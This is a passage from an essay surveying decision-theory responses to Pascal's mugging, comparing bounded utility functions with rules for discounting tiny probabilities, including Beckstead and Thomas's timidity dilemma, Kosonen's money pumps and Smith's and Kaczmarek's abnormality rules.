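| Lives promised | Utility | Expected gain at 10^−20 | Expected gain at 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−6 | 10^−26 | 10^−14 |
| A billion | 1/2 | 5 × 10^−21 | 5 × 10^−9 |
| A googolplex | just under 1 | just under 10^−20 | just under 10^−8 |

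Paying the mugger costs 10^−12 units of utility. Before the sky opened, no promise was worth that. Afterwards, a promise of 1,000 lives still isn't, but a promise of a billion lives is worth 5,000 times the cost. In general, no promise is worth paying for if the probability that it will be kept is below 10^−12, but a large enough one is if the probability is higher.

With bounded utility, you can use the same probabilities for side bets on the mugger's honesty. The physicist in *Pascal's Muggle* can also believe his colleague's equations, because the number of lives at stake doesn't affect how probable they are. De Blanc proved that expected utilities always converge when utility is bounded.

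The protection depends on where the limit is. Bostrom's Pascal assigns a probability of 10^−16 to the mugger keeping his promise, and values his wallet at one happy day. He can refuse every promise if no amount of happiness is worth more to him than 10^16 happy days, or about 27 trillion years of them. If his limit were 10^20 days, the mugger could again promise enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile. On the curve above, saving any number of people is less than a billion times as good as saving the first person, a limit many people will find too low. But if the limit is raised, refusing is safe only at lower probabilities.

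Christiano thinks a very high limit would be less troublesome than this suggests. He argues that if an outcome worth 3↑↑↑3 can be achieved, the best way to achieve it is probably to keep your options open, find out what is going on and stay sane. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a case in which paying a stranger looks even better.

### Is refusing the mugger the same as having a limit?

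Mennen, who criticised the leverage penalty, thinks that anyone who would refuse the mugger however much he promised already has a bounded utility function. If your utility is unbounded and you prefer A to B, he argues, then for any probability above zero there is some outcome C so good that you would accept B instead of A for that chance of C. If A is keeping five dollars and B is losing them, you would pay the mugger for a good enough promise. Someone who claims to have unbounded utility but would never pay is therefore contradicting himself.

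The argument assumes that the probability of C stays the same as C gets better, and that the person maximises expected utility. A defender of the leverage penalty rejects the first assumption. Someone who ignores very small probabilities rejects the second, and no utility function, bounded or otherwise, describes all their choices. We can therefore infer from a person's refusal that they have a limit only if we can rule out these other explanations.

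Mennen has another example in which nothing is very improbable. Humanity can grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives. Alternatively, it can take a gamble with a 10% chance of producing 10^102 such people and a 90% chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times as many expected lives:

0.1 × 10^102 = 10^101

Mennen expects almost everyone to choose the 10^100 lives and to think the gamble is crazy. Distrust of a mugger can't explain this choice.

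The example counts against linear utility, but it doesn't show that utility has a limit. Suppose someone's utility is the number of zeros in the population size, with extinction counting as 0. For them, the safe option has a utility of 100 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.1 × 102 = 10.2, so they also refuse the gamble. Yet their utility has no limit, so a mugger can still tempt them by promising a population with enough zeros.

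A reader objected that our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable and that ethics often requires us to overrule them. Russell and Isaacs likewise distrust the intuition that we should refuse long shots at huge prizes. They mention an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another would to save 2,000. Mennen replied that we have a good reason to correct that mistake, because both numbers are tiny compared with the total and any smooth curve is nearly straight over such a short stretch. The same reasoning doesn't show that 10^102 lives are a hundred times as good as 10^100.

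### What the theorems about choice require

A firmer argument for limiting utility comes from the foundations of decision theory. Theorists usually justify expected utility with a representation theorem, which shows that anyone whose preferences follow certain rules chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem takes probabilities as given and allows utility to be unbounded, but it covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the theorem doesn't prove that a person who maximises expected utility over these gambles will also do so when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Bostrom's mugger offers a finite gamble, so the theorem applies to his calculations, but it doesn't support summing over every hypothesis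 that a computer can express.

Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts (Gaifman and Liu, 2017, *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*). These acts can have infinitely many possible consequences. According to *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, Peter Fishburn showed in 1970, sixteen years after Savage published his theory, that its axioms imply bounded utility.

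A version of the St Petersburg gamble shows why. Roughly, under Savage's seventh axiom, an act g is at least as good as an act f if g is at least as good as every consequence f could have.

1. Suppose utility has no upper limit. We can then build a gamble S with a 1/2 chance of a prize worth at least 2, a 1/4 chance of one worth at least 4, and so on. If we cut S off after n flips, what remains is worth at least n. So S is better than any single outcome.
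2. Let S+ be the same gamble with a slightly better prize for heads on the first flip. Savage's other axioms imply that S+ is better than S.
3. Each prize in S+ is a single outcome, so S is better than every one of them. By the seventh axiom, S is at least as good as S+, which contradicts step 2.

If utility has an upper limit, nobody can construct S. But the contradiction could also be a reason to doubt the seventh axiom. One reader of the summary at first thought it was self-evident, but became less sure after considering the St Petersburg gamble.

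Other axioms allow unbounded utility. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, gave axioms that permit some gambles with infinitely many outcomes and guarantee that each gamble they cover has a finite expected utility. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extended Savage's result and several others to unbounded utility, which lets them handle common distributions such as the bell curve.

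*Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms so that they don't rank some of the more pathological gambles. It compares this to measuring the area under a curve. An endless sine wave has no total area, but mathematicians don't conclude that numbers must have an upper limit. A critic replied that this was like claiming to escape Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can meet certain reasonable conditions, by leaving out the elections that cause the trouble. The author answered that Savage's axioms leave out even more, because they exclude everyone with unbounded utility.

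These alternatives show that a commitment to expected utility does not by itself require utility to be bounded. They help most when the troublesome gambles are rare. But for someone with linear utility and only a complexity penalty, every option contains such a gamble. If the theory doesn't rank those gambles, this person can't use it even to choose what to have for dinner. To use it, they must also assign low enough probabilities to the largest payoffs, as the leverage penalty is meant to do.

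### A gamble that is better than itself

Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* reaches a contradiction without assuming that anyone has a utility function. His simplest proof needs three assumptions:

- **Antisymmetry.** A and B are never each better than the other.
- **Unbounded utilities.** There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that you would give up any one of them for an even chance of the next, with some fixed baseline otherwise.
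- **Dominance.** If you replace every part of a gamble with something better and keep the probabilities the same, the whole gamble gets better. This holds even if it has infinitely many parts.

For example, suppose you value lives linearly and can save 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 or more people, with the number tripling each time. Gamble G saves nobody with probability 1/2, one person with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. Now replace each outcome with an even chance of the next:

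| Outcome in G | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 lives | 1/2 | an even chance of 1 life or none |
| 1 life | 1/4 | an even chance of 3 lives or none |
| 3 lives | 1/8 | an even chance of 9 lives or none |
| 9 lives | 1/16 | an even chance of 27 lives or none |

Every replacement is an improvement. For instance, an even chance of saving three people is worth one and a half lives, while the outcome it replaces is worth one. The new gamble is therefore better than G by dominance.

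But the new gamble is G. It saves nobody half the time, because every replacement has an even chance of failing. It saves one person with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, three with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on down the table. G is therefore better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

If outcomes can also be bad without limit, an even weaker principle fails. It says that a gamble whose every part is better than nothing is itself better than nothing, and likewise for worse. Consider outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. They contribute

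0.5 − 0.75 + 1.125 − 1.6875 + …

If you pair the gamble's outcomes in order, the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is worse than nothing. But if you set the first outcome aside and pair the rest in order, that outcome and every pair are better than nothing, so the gamble would have to be both better and worse than nothing.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, but he grants that the assumption describes what someone wants, so it isn't clear that they can reject it. Yudkowsky had made this point about an earlier argument for a limit. "The utility function is not up for grabs", he wrote. "I love life without limit or upper bound." Christiano thinks someone who feels this way should probably stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, at least when deciding what to do.

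Several readers preferred to reject gambles with infinitely many outcomes, since the proof depends on one, G. Christiano answers by supposing that a child may one day face any of infinitely many decisions, each with only finitely many outcomes. Her parents' choice of how to raise her affects all those decisions, so it has infinitely many possible outcomes.

A money pump is a series of trades that each look attractive but leave someone paying for what they could have kept for free. In Russell and Isaacs's example, Lin falls into one when she pays $50 to avoid hearing how her St Petersburg ticket has turned out. The same problem can arise without a ticket. Suppose someone values years of life linearly, and long lives are likely enough that their life expectancy is infinite, although they are certain to die eventually. A genie offers to tell them how long they will live and then to sell them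 a fresh draw of their lifespan for $100. The number they hear will be finite, so the fresh draw will look better and they will pay. But before hearing the number, they would have preferred to keep their original prospects and the $100.

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's losses to her violation of an extended form of Savage's sure-thing principle. Their version extends the principle from questions with finitely many possible answers to questions with infinitely many.

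They argue that the reasons for the two versions are much the same. Besides the money pumps, they use an example from Arntzenius about taking advice. Suppose a friend who shares all of Lin's beliefs and values has seen the result of the stranger's ticket. He isn't allowed to tell her the result, but he can advise her whether to swap. She should surely take his advice. Yet she would rather commit to the swap now, because she knows he will advise against it whatever he has seen.

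Bounded utility satisfies the extended principle, but so do some preferences that no bounded real-valued utility function can represent. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who thinks a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park, relative to staying at home. She always chooses the option with the higher chance of the aquarium and considers the park only to break ties. These preferences violate neither version of the principle. But she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for one chance in a googolplex of seeing the aquarium, so she is still an easy victim of Pascal's mugging.

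### The devil's sixteenth offer

People with bounded utility also refuse offers that look excellent. In a puzzle by Beckstead and Thomas, the devil's nth ticket offers 10^n years of happy life with probability 0.999^n. Trading each ticket for the next multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, so someone with linear utility accepts all 50,000 trades, although the last ticket has only about a 1.9 × 10^−22 chance of working.

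Now suppose the person's utility for y years is y / (y + 10^12), which never reaches 1. They accept the first 15 trades and hold a ticket with a 98.5% chance of giving them 10^15 years. They refuse the sixteenth because 10^15 years already has a utility of 0.999001. A longer life has a utility below 1, and multiplying that by 0.999 to account for the lower probability gives less than 0.999. They would refuse the same 0.1% relative drop in probability even if the devil offered a googolplex years, or 3↑↑↑3.

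Stopping with a 98.5% chance of a quadrillion years seems much wiser than going on to almost certain death. But the refusal is an example of timidity, and Beckstead and Thomas show that the only alternatives are fanaticism and an intransitive ranking. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any sure good x, however large, and any probability p, however small.
2. Suppose the theory is not timid. Then there is some standard for what counts as a slight drop in probability, such as 0.1%, by which a big enough increase in the prize always outweighs a slight drop.
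3. Starting from x for sure, we can therefore find a better prospect with probability 0.999, a still better one with probability 0.999^2, and so on. If p is one in a trillion, we reach it in about 27,600 steps.
4. If the ranking is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. A chance p of some finite prize is then better than having x for sure. Since x and p could be anything, the theory is fanatical.

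The proof doesn't use utility or expected value, so changing the decision rule can't avoid it. A reader of Christiano's post found essentially the same argument in Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, which credits a comment by Wei Dai. For someone who maximises expected utility, being timid is the same as having an upper limit on utility. Without a limit, for any outcome x and any probability p above zero, some prize is more than 1/p times as good as x, so a chance p of that prize is better than x for sure.

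Beckstead and Thomas say little about intransitive rankings and are not inclined to accept them. Someone who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, is open to a simple money pump. The devil can charge them a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first, then offer the same 50,000 trades again.

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to answer a possible defence of timidity, that 0.1% of an enormous prize is a lot to lose. A machine will save 1,000 people if someone draws the golden ticket, which has a one-in-ten chance. Suppose that, on a timid theory, no number of extra lives justifies reducing this chance to 0.099. The first adjustment to the machine makes it save 10,000 people 99% of the time it runs and 999 people the other 1%, which seems a clear improvement. The second changes these numbers to 100,000 and 998, and so on. After 1,000 adjustments, it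 saves 10^1,003 people or nobody, which is the trade the theory rules out. The theory therefore implies that at some step, saving ten times as many people could not make up for losing one person in an outcome 99 times less likely.

### Lives in another galaxy

Timidity also makes remote events relevant to decisions that can't affect them. If utility is a bounded function of how well the whole universe goes, how close it is to the limit depends partly on what happens in other galaxies. If enough good things happened there long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have hardly any value.

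When we know what has happened elsewhere, this mostly reduces the value of every way of helping by a similar proportion, so we can still rank them. The ranking can change when we are uncertain. Suppose there is an even chance that a distant galaxy contains 10^22 happy lives, and otherwise it is empty. Utility depends on the total number of lives, on the same curve as before, and our own galaxy will be empty unless we choose one of two projects:

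- The small project creates 10^22 lives here with a probability of 5 × 10^−13, and can succeed only if the other galaxy is empty.
- The large project creates 10^34 lives here with a probability of 1/2, and succeeds only if the other galaxy is full.

The large project is a trillion times more likely to succeed and would create a trillion times as many lives. But if it succeeds, the other galaxy has already brought utility to within 10^−13 of the limit. The expected gains are roughly:

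small project: 5 × 10^−13 × 1 = 5 × 10^−13

large project: 1/2 × 10^−13 = 5 × 10^−14

The small project comes out ten times better, although neither project can affect the distant galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid ranking has some consequence of this kind, provided distant lives don't count for less. Such consequences dramatically violate separability, the principle that things you cannot affect should not change how you rank your options. Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* considers whether principles like separability support fanaticism.

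Applying the limit only to the difference that you yourself make could avoid the problem, but it can make a group's combined result much worse. Suppose each of a thousand donors can either save ten people for sure or take an independent one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand. If each donor's limit is close to the value of saving ten people, they all choose the sure option and save 10,000 people between them. If they had all gambled, about a hundred would have succeeded, saving about 100,000 people, and the chance of saving fewer than 10,000 would have been negligible.

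Beckstead and Thomas describe other costs that don't depend on distant lives:

- **Even odds.** A fair coin decides between 10^10 years of happy life and an hour of misery. You could instead have 10^80 years if it lands heads, at the price of one more second of misery if it lands tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the limit, you should refuse, because the extra second matters more than the extra years.
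- **Doubts in Utopia.** Everyone in Utopia has an excellent life, and good records show that their ancestors did too. A conspiracy theory says that someone forged the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are genuine. Another would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. A bounded utility function may favour the second policy, because if the records are genuine, the world is already about as good as it can be. So the limit leads to long shots of its own.
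- **Threats.** Yudkowsky's first mugger threatened to kill people, so stopping him requires a lower limit on utility too. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to accept, because extra years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. Someone near the lower limit would turn down a deal that greatly reduced the suffering they might face if it also made that suffering slightly more likely.

A higher limit makes these verdicts rarer in practice, since they arise only when outcomes are close to it, but it also lets the mugger promise more utility. There may be no limit that lets someone both treat 10^80 years as much better than 10^10 at even odds and refuse a mugger whose story has a probability of 10^−20.

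### Can value be unlimited if utility is not?

Some of these verdicts seem wrong because they suggest that a trillion extra lives would hardly matter, but a defender of bounded utility can deny this. In expected utility theory, utilities determine how someone ranks gambles. They must rise as outcomes get better, but not necessarily in proportion to the outcomes' value. A civilisation of 10^102 happy people could be a hundred times as good as one of 10^100, though both have utilities close to 1. Someone with these utilities would still choose the larger civilisation if it carried no extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude pure risk aversion, meaning caution about value itself.

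Separating value from utility lets a utilitarian keep the view that helping n people does n times as much good as helping one. It also explains why someone can refuse Mennen's gamble without thinking the extra lives are worthless. But it doesn't change the choices. The person still refuses the devil's sixteenth offer and still prefers the small project because of what may have happened in another galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas define timidity by how a theory ranks uncertain prospects, so the distinction doesn't make the theory less timid.

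Bounded utility also requires extreme caution. Someone who would rather save ten people for sure than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven shows ordinary caution, and their utility could still rise without limit, though ever more slowly. To avoid fanaticism, they must be so cautious that, past some point, no improvement could justify even a slight extra risk. People may be entitled to take that attitude towards their own lives, but it is harder to see why an adviser's caution should decide how many other people live.

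The defence also assumes that outcomes have amounts of value that do not depend on how we ought to rank gambles. Broome doubts that "how much better?" has a clear meaning independent of those rankings. If we instead use expected value theory to define the question, the utility curve also measures value.

Buchak's theory represents caution separately from utility, by adjusting the weight given to probabilities. Suppose a cautious person squares the probability of a prize before multiplying it by the prize's utility. A chance of 10^−20 then counts as 10^−40, but if utility has no limit, the mugger can offset this by promising something 10^20 times as good. The same is true of any adjustment that gives every positive probability some positive weight. In Buchak's theory, caution therefore stops the mugger only if utility is also bounded. Beckstead and Thomas think it most natural to read that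 bound as a limit on how good outcomes can be.

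## Ignoring small probabilities

Small-probability discounting gives the lowest probabilities no weight. You still believe there is a one in 10^16 chance that the mugger will keep his promise, but you ignore that chance when you decide whether to pay.

The idea is nearly three hundred years older than the mugging. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1714 as an answer to the St Petersburg gamble. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, describes its simplest form, which has three steps:

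1. List an option's possible outcomes and delete every one whose probability is below some threshold.
2. Scale up the probabilities of the remaining outcomes so that they add up to one.
3. Calculate the expected utility from those.

If Pascal pays Bostrom's mugger, he has a 10^−16 chance of 10^18 happy days and otherwise loses one day. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a million, he treats paying as a certain loss, however many days the mugger promises.

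The rule also seems to solve the problem of convergence. With a threshold of one in a million, the sum has at most a million terms, because no more than a million different outcomes can each be that probable. The rule doesn't alter beliefs, so evidence can still change them. If the sky opens and your probability for the mugger's claim rises from 10^−20 to 10^−8, it may pass a lower threshold.

### May you ignore them, or must you?

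The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 that a rational person may ignore very small probabilities but doesn't have to. He wanted to give a sensible value to the Pasadena game, the gamble that makes Hájek's choice of dinner impossible. Once you ignore the longest runs of coin flips, only finitely many prizes are left and the game has an ordinary expected value. Smith proposed no single threshold for every situation. He also allowed that the rule might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which is the kind Bostrom's mugger offers.

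Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, makes discounting a requirement. His reason is that people who maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up "poor and on death's door" when they needn't have. Kosonen reports his threshold along with two older ones:

| Author | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day |
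| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between the chances that men of 47 and 37 die within a day |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A run of about 50 tails from a fair coin |

Monton thinks each person may set their own threshold, within reason. The two older thresholds are far too high for modern purposes, because under them astronomers could stop looking for asteroids. Monton's threshold is low enough that asteroid risks still count, but the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger's promise is only five times smaller than the threshold, so he would still hand his wallet to a mugger with a slightly more believable story.

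Monton's reason for ignoring small probabilities is that you won't face enough such gambles for your results to average out, whether or not a mugger offers them. A common argument for maximising expected utility is that, over many gambles, your average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. But you would have to accept a gamble with a 10^−16 chance of success about 10^16 times before you could expect to win once. Kosonen imagines Satan offering to toss a biased coin every fifty years for a billion years. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer agony until the next toss. If it ever lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, but the chance of that is one in a googolplex. Maximising expected utility means accepting the offer, although refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better. This argument supports ignoring a small chance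 only if you won't face many others like it.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a different reason, which is that our evidence may be too coarse to determine very small probabilities. Our evidence about the mugger is surely that coarse. But if it can't distinguish 10^−16 from zero, it probably can't distinguish 10^−16 from 10^−14 either, so it gives us no particular reason to choose zero.

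### Making a risk disappear

Suppose a factory has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a fatal explosion this year, and the threshold for ignoring a risk is one in a million. This risk is above the threshold, so it counts. Now suppose that any of 1,000 valves could cause the explosion, each with a chance of 1 in 100 million. If you list these as separate outcomes, each falls below the threshold and the factory looks safe.

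There is often no single natural way to divide the outcomes. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines drilling into a wall that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing asbestos, which is equally likely to be blue or brown. With a threshold of 1 in 15,000, you must consider the risk of releasing asbestos, but you may ignore both the risk of releasing blue asbestos and the risk of releasing brown asbestos.

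If you apply the rule to the most detailed description available, distinguishing every possible quantity and mixture of dust, every outcome of drilling falls below the threshold, including the harmless ones. You would then ignore every outcome and have no expected utility to calculate. The same would happen when you chose a restaurant. Another suggestion is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less probable than some other outcome. With enough detail, though, all the outcomes may be about equally improbable, so you would ignore none of them and the mugger's promise would count again.

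Kosonen considers a better answer, which is to treat two outcomes as the same if you don't care which happens. That groups blue and brown asbestos together, but it doesn't help when the outcomes differ slightly in value. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game that picks a whole number at random between −1 and some very large N and pays you that many dollars. You would be foolish not to play. Yet each prize is different, and if N is large enough, each has a probability below the threshold.

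### Worse prizes and circular preferences

Deleting outcomes can also make you choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. The simplest case is a free ticket with a tiny chance of winning a million dollars, which the rule treats as worthless. Using the ignored outcomes to break ties solves that problem, but Kosonen gives another example with no tie. She sets the threshold at 3% to keep the arithmetic easy.

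| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Option B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Option B pays at least as much as A whatever happens. But A has only a 1% chance of paying $100 and B has a 2% chance, so the rule deletes the $100 prize from both. Scaling up what remains gives

A: (0.50 × $10) / 0.99 ≈ $5.05

B: (0.49 × $10) / 0.98 = $5.00

The rule therefore favours A, because it ignores B's extra chance of a large prize but counts A's chance of $10 in the same situation.

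You could avoid this result by ignoring improbable situations instead of improbable prizes. In the table, you would ignore both 1% columns, find the two options equal and let the larger prize break the tie. But then your preferences can go round in a circle. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and you ignore situations with a probability below 2%:

- Ticket A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
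- Ticket B pays $10 whatever the number is.
- Ticket C pays $1,000 if the number is 1, and otherwise $1.

When you compare A with B, you count the 2% chance of a 1 or a 2, so A is worth $20 and beats B. When you compare B with C, you ignore the 1% chance of a 1, so B is worth $10 and C only $1. When you compare C with A, you have to treat 1 and 2 as separate situations, because the tickets pay the same on 1 and different amounts on 2. You ignore both, so C is worth $1 and A nothing. You therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

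### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas call the common form of the rule "fatally flawed" and construct a better one, tail discounting. It ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores those in the two tails, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, an outcome is in the upper tail if the chance of doing at least that well is below one in a million. The lower tail works the same way.

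Tail discounting handles all the cases so far. In Pruss's game, you ignore only the very highest and lowest prizes. The 1,000 ways for the factory to explode are together at the bottom of the ranking, so you ignore at most a one-in-a-million chance there, and nine tenths of the risk still counts. Tail discounting also never favours an option that does worse in some situations and better in none.

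Ignoring probabilities below a threshold makes choices extremely sensitive to small differences in probability near the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, under this policy, creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the two probabilities differ by a few trillionths of a per cent. Above the threshold, a large enough prize can still outweigh any sure good. For example, if the threshold is 0.00001 and utility has no limit, then for any sure good, a 0.000011 chance of some finite prize is better. Beckstead and Thomas see no way to set the threshold so that it excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else, though they suggest that a vague threshold might help.

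The mugger can exploit this. Suppose you already have exactly a one-in-a-million chance of winning 10^18 happy days. Tail discounting lets you ignore it. The mugger offers to increase that chance by 10^−16 in return for your wallet. You still ignore the best millionth of the possibilities, but now a sliver of the prize lies outside it, worth about

10^−16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days

The wallet costs one happy day, so you hand it over, for the same gain of 99 days that persuaded Bostrom's Pascal.

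Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that the problem is general. Some gambles have only improbable outcomes. A discounter shouldn't ignore every outcome of such a gamble, so they need a procedure for deciding which ones to ignore. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of expected utility theory or leads to circular preferences. He argues that the dilemma also applies to tail discounting, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't avoid it.

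### Risks that add up

Yoaav Isaacs objected in 2016 that someone who ignores small probabilities will run terrible risks for almost no reward. For example, they might cross the road every day without looking, ignoring a small risk each time even though the risks add up.

Nicholas Smith and Monton reply that you should judge similar choices together. The blog post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly says that people wear seatbelts to reduce their overall risk, not just the risk on one journey. This reply deals with the case of crossing the road and fits the argument about long-run averages, but it also makes the mugger harder to dismiss. If Pascal expects to meet ten unrelated muggers and gives each a one in 10^16 chance of being honest, the chance that at least one is honest is about one in a quadrillion, which is above Monton's threshold.

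The reply is harder to apply when different people make the choices. In one of Kosonen's examples, an asteroid is approaching and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits, although they would almost certainly have stopped it if they had all fired. The operators could instead consider what they can achieve as a group. But that violates separability, because whether an operator should fire then depends on how many others there are, and a lone operator with the same chance of success should not fire.

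### Five numbers out of seven

Judging choices together doesn't help with a single gamble that unfolds in stages. Kosonen describes a lottery in which learning part of the result makes you reverse your plan. She uses it against the related proposal that you should ignore whatever you know won't happen, but it is an equally good objection to ignoring probabilities below a threshold.

Suppose you value money linearly and ignore probabilities below 1 in a million. You hold a ticket that pays $10,000 if you guess at least five of seven numbers, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If you succeed, the organisers will offer to swap it for a ticket that pays a billion dollars if you guessed all seven. The probability of guessing all seven is 1 in 10 million.

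Before the draw, you ignore the billion dollars, so a plan to swap looks worthless. Your present ticket is worth about a dollar. But you can foresee that if you hear you have five numbers right, the chance of having all seven will have risen to

(1 / 10,000,000) / (1 / 10,000) = 1 in 1,000

The second ticket will then be worth a million dollars to you, and you will swap. To prevent this, you would now pay 50 cents to stop the organisers from making the offer, even though you could have kept your ticket for nothing. By ordinary expected value, the plan to swap was worth $100 all along.

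*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) traces such losses to violations of two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity and independence. Independence requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y, with the same alternative otherwise. You violate it if you prefer the second ticket once you have five numbers, but prefer the first when having five numbers is itself only a 1-in-10,000 possibility. Somebody can push any outcome of a gamble below the threshold by making the gamble part of a larger one. Tail discounting has the same weakness.

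You could stick to a decision, made before the draw, to refuse the swap. But then, with five numbers right, you would turn down a 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion dollars in favor of $10,000, because the chance was smaller when you decided. Kosonen argues that combining discounting with a policy of sticking to plans has untenable results.

### A spell and a snowfall

A threshold also fails to distinguish between two offers that most people would treat very differently. Kaczmarek imagines a shifty man who asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. He also imagines a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, she will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but he would refuse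 the man's and accept the warlord's.

He thinks the difference is that snow in Los Angeles, though very unlikely, would not change our picture of the world, because we know cold snaps happen, while a working spell would force us to abandon our best understanding of how things work. His first proposal is therefore that you may ignore possibilities that would require a large enough change to your model of the world, meaning your beliefs about its laws, its history and your place in it.

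Uncertainty about the right model causes trouble for this proposal. Suppose you have 50% credence in each of two theories of physics. On the first, turning on a device in your garage would destroy the world, and on the second, that is impossible. Averaged over both theories, the disaster may seem far-fetched enough to ignore, but nobody in this position should turn the device on. Kaczmarek therefore revises his rule to count an outcome as outlandish, and let you ignore it, if it occurs only in models that together receive a tiny share of your credence. The revised rule lets you ignore the spell, which works only in such models, but not the snow, which falls in models that you believe.

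Martin Smith lets you ignore outcomes that are abnormal enough, where an outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need special explanation, given your evidence. If a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes took an hour, something would have to explain the delay, such as a breakdown. If an opponent at poker gets an unusually good hand, nothing needs explaining, because she had to get some hand. Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal, and lets you ignore those above a threshold. You then weigh the rest by their probabilities as usual.

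This solves the problem of the factory. "One valve or another fails" needs no more explanation than the failure of whichever valve would need the least. The degree of abnormality of "X or Y" is therefore the lower of the two degrees:

ab(X or Y) = min(ab(X), ab(Y))

So if you have to consider an explosion, you have to consider at least one of the ways it could happen, however finely you divide them.

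Kaczmarek believes that Smith would disagree with him about whether you may ignore the chance of saving the children in the warlord case. Snow in Los Angeles might well need a special explanation, which would make it abnormal on Smith's account, but it fits Kaczmarek's model of the world. Kaczmarek also thinks his own rule handles uncertainty about what is normal better. Neither author insists that you ignore the far-fetched outcome. Kaczmarek leans towards letting people take a chance on magic, but he sees that, given two equally outlandish bets, you might ignore the one with the larger prize and count the other, and so choose the worse bet.

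### Is abnormality a reason to ignore something?

Cases other than muggings support Smith's distinction. We ask for an explanation when a familiar journey ends in a crash, but not when a particular lottery ticket wins. Smith uses the distinction to explain why people would drive to a pharmacy to cure a friend's headache, at some small risk of killing a pedestrian, but would refuse to enter an innocent person in a lottery that would kill them if their ticket were drawn. People would refuse even if the lottery had so many tickets that the drive was more likely to kill someone.

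It is less clear that abnormality should decide which outcomes to leave out. Someone who cares only about whether the innocent person survives has reason to choose the lottery. Our reluctance may come from a moral objection to using a person in that way, not from a view about how to handle uncertainty. Smith himself raises a case in which his rule seems to let you ignore too much. A damaged roof rests on 20 supports and will collapse if any one of them fails. The failure of any particular support would be abnormal, so the collapse is no less abnormal, and you may be able to ignore it. But if each support has an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof has about a one in three chance of collapsing. Smith leaves this problem open, but notes that a probability threshold does no better, because you could divide the collapse into many improbable versions.

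Kaczmarek's rule reintroduces probability, since it depends on how much credence you give to a set of models. It therefore needs a threshold for models and must specify how detailed a model may be. If models include the exact state of the atmosphere, you will scarcely believe any model in which it snows in Los Angeles next week, so the snow becomes outlandish too. Kaczmarek would have to limit models to fairly general claims about the world.

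Both rules also fail to exclude many improbable outcomes. No ticket in a fair lottery is abnormal, and neither is a long run of tails, so a genuine St Petersburg gamble still has infinite expected value. Kaczmarek accepts this because he wants to protect fanatics from muggers, not refute fanaticism. He expects that a mugger who keeps raising the stakes will eventually have to claim something that conflicts with our understanding of the world. But known physics may allow some 10^80 centuries of future life, so a mugger can promise a great deal before making such a claim.

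### Abnormality under an open sky

When the sky opens, as it does for the listener in *Pascal's Muggle*, the most normal course of events is no longer available. Every explanation of what he sees is strange. On Smith's account, you find how abnormal an outcome is, given something else, by subtraction:

ab(X given Y) = ab(X and Y) − ab(Y)

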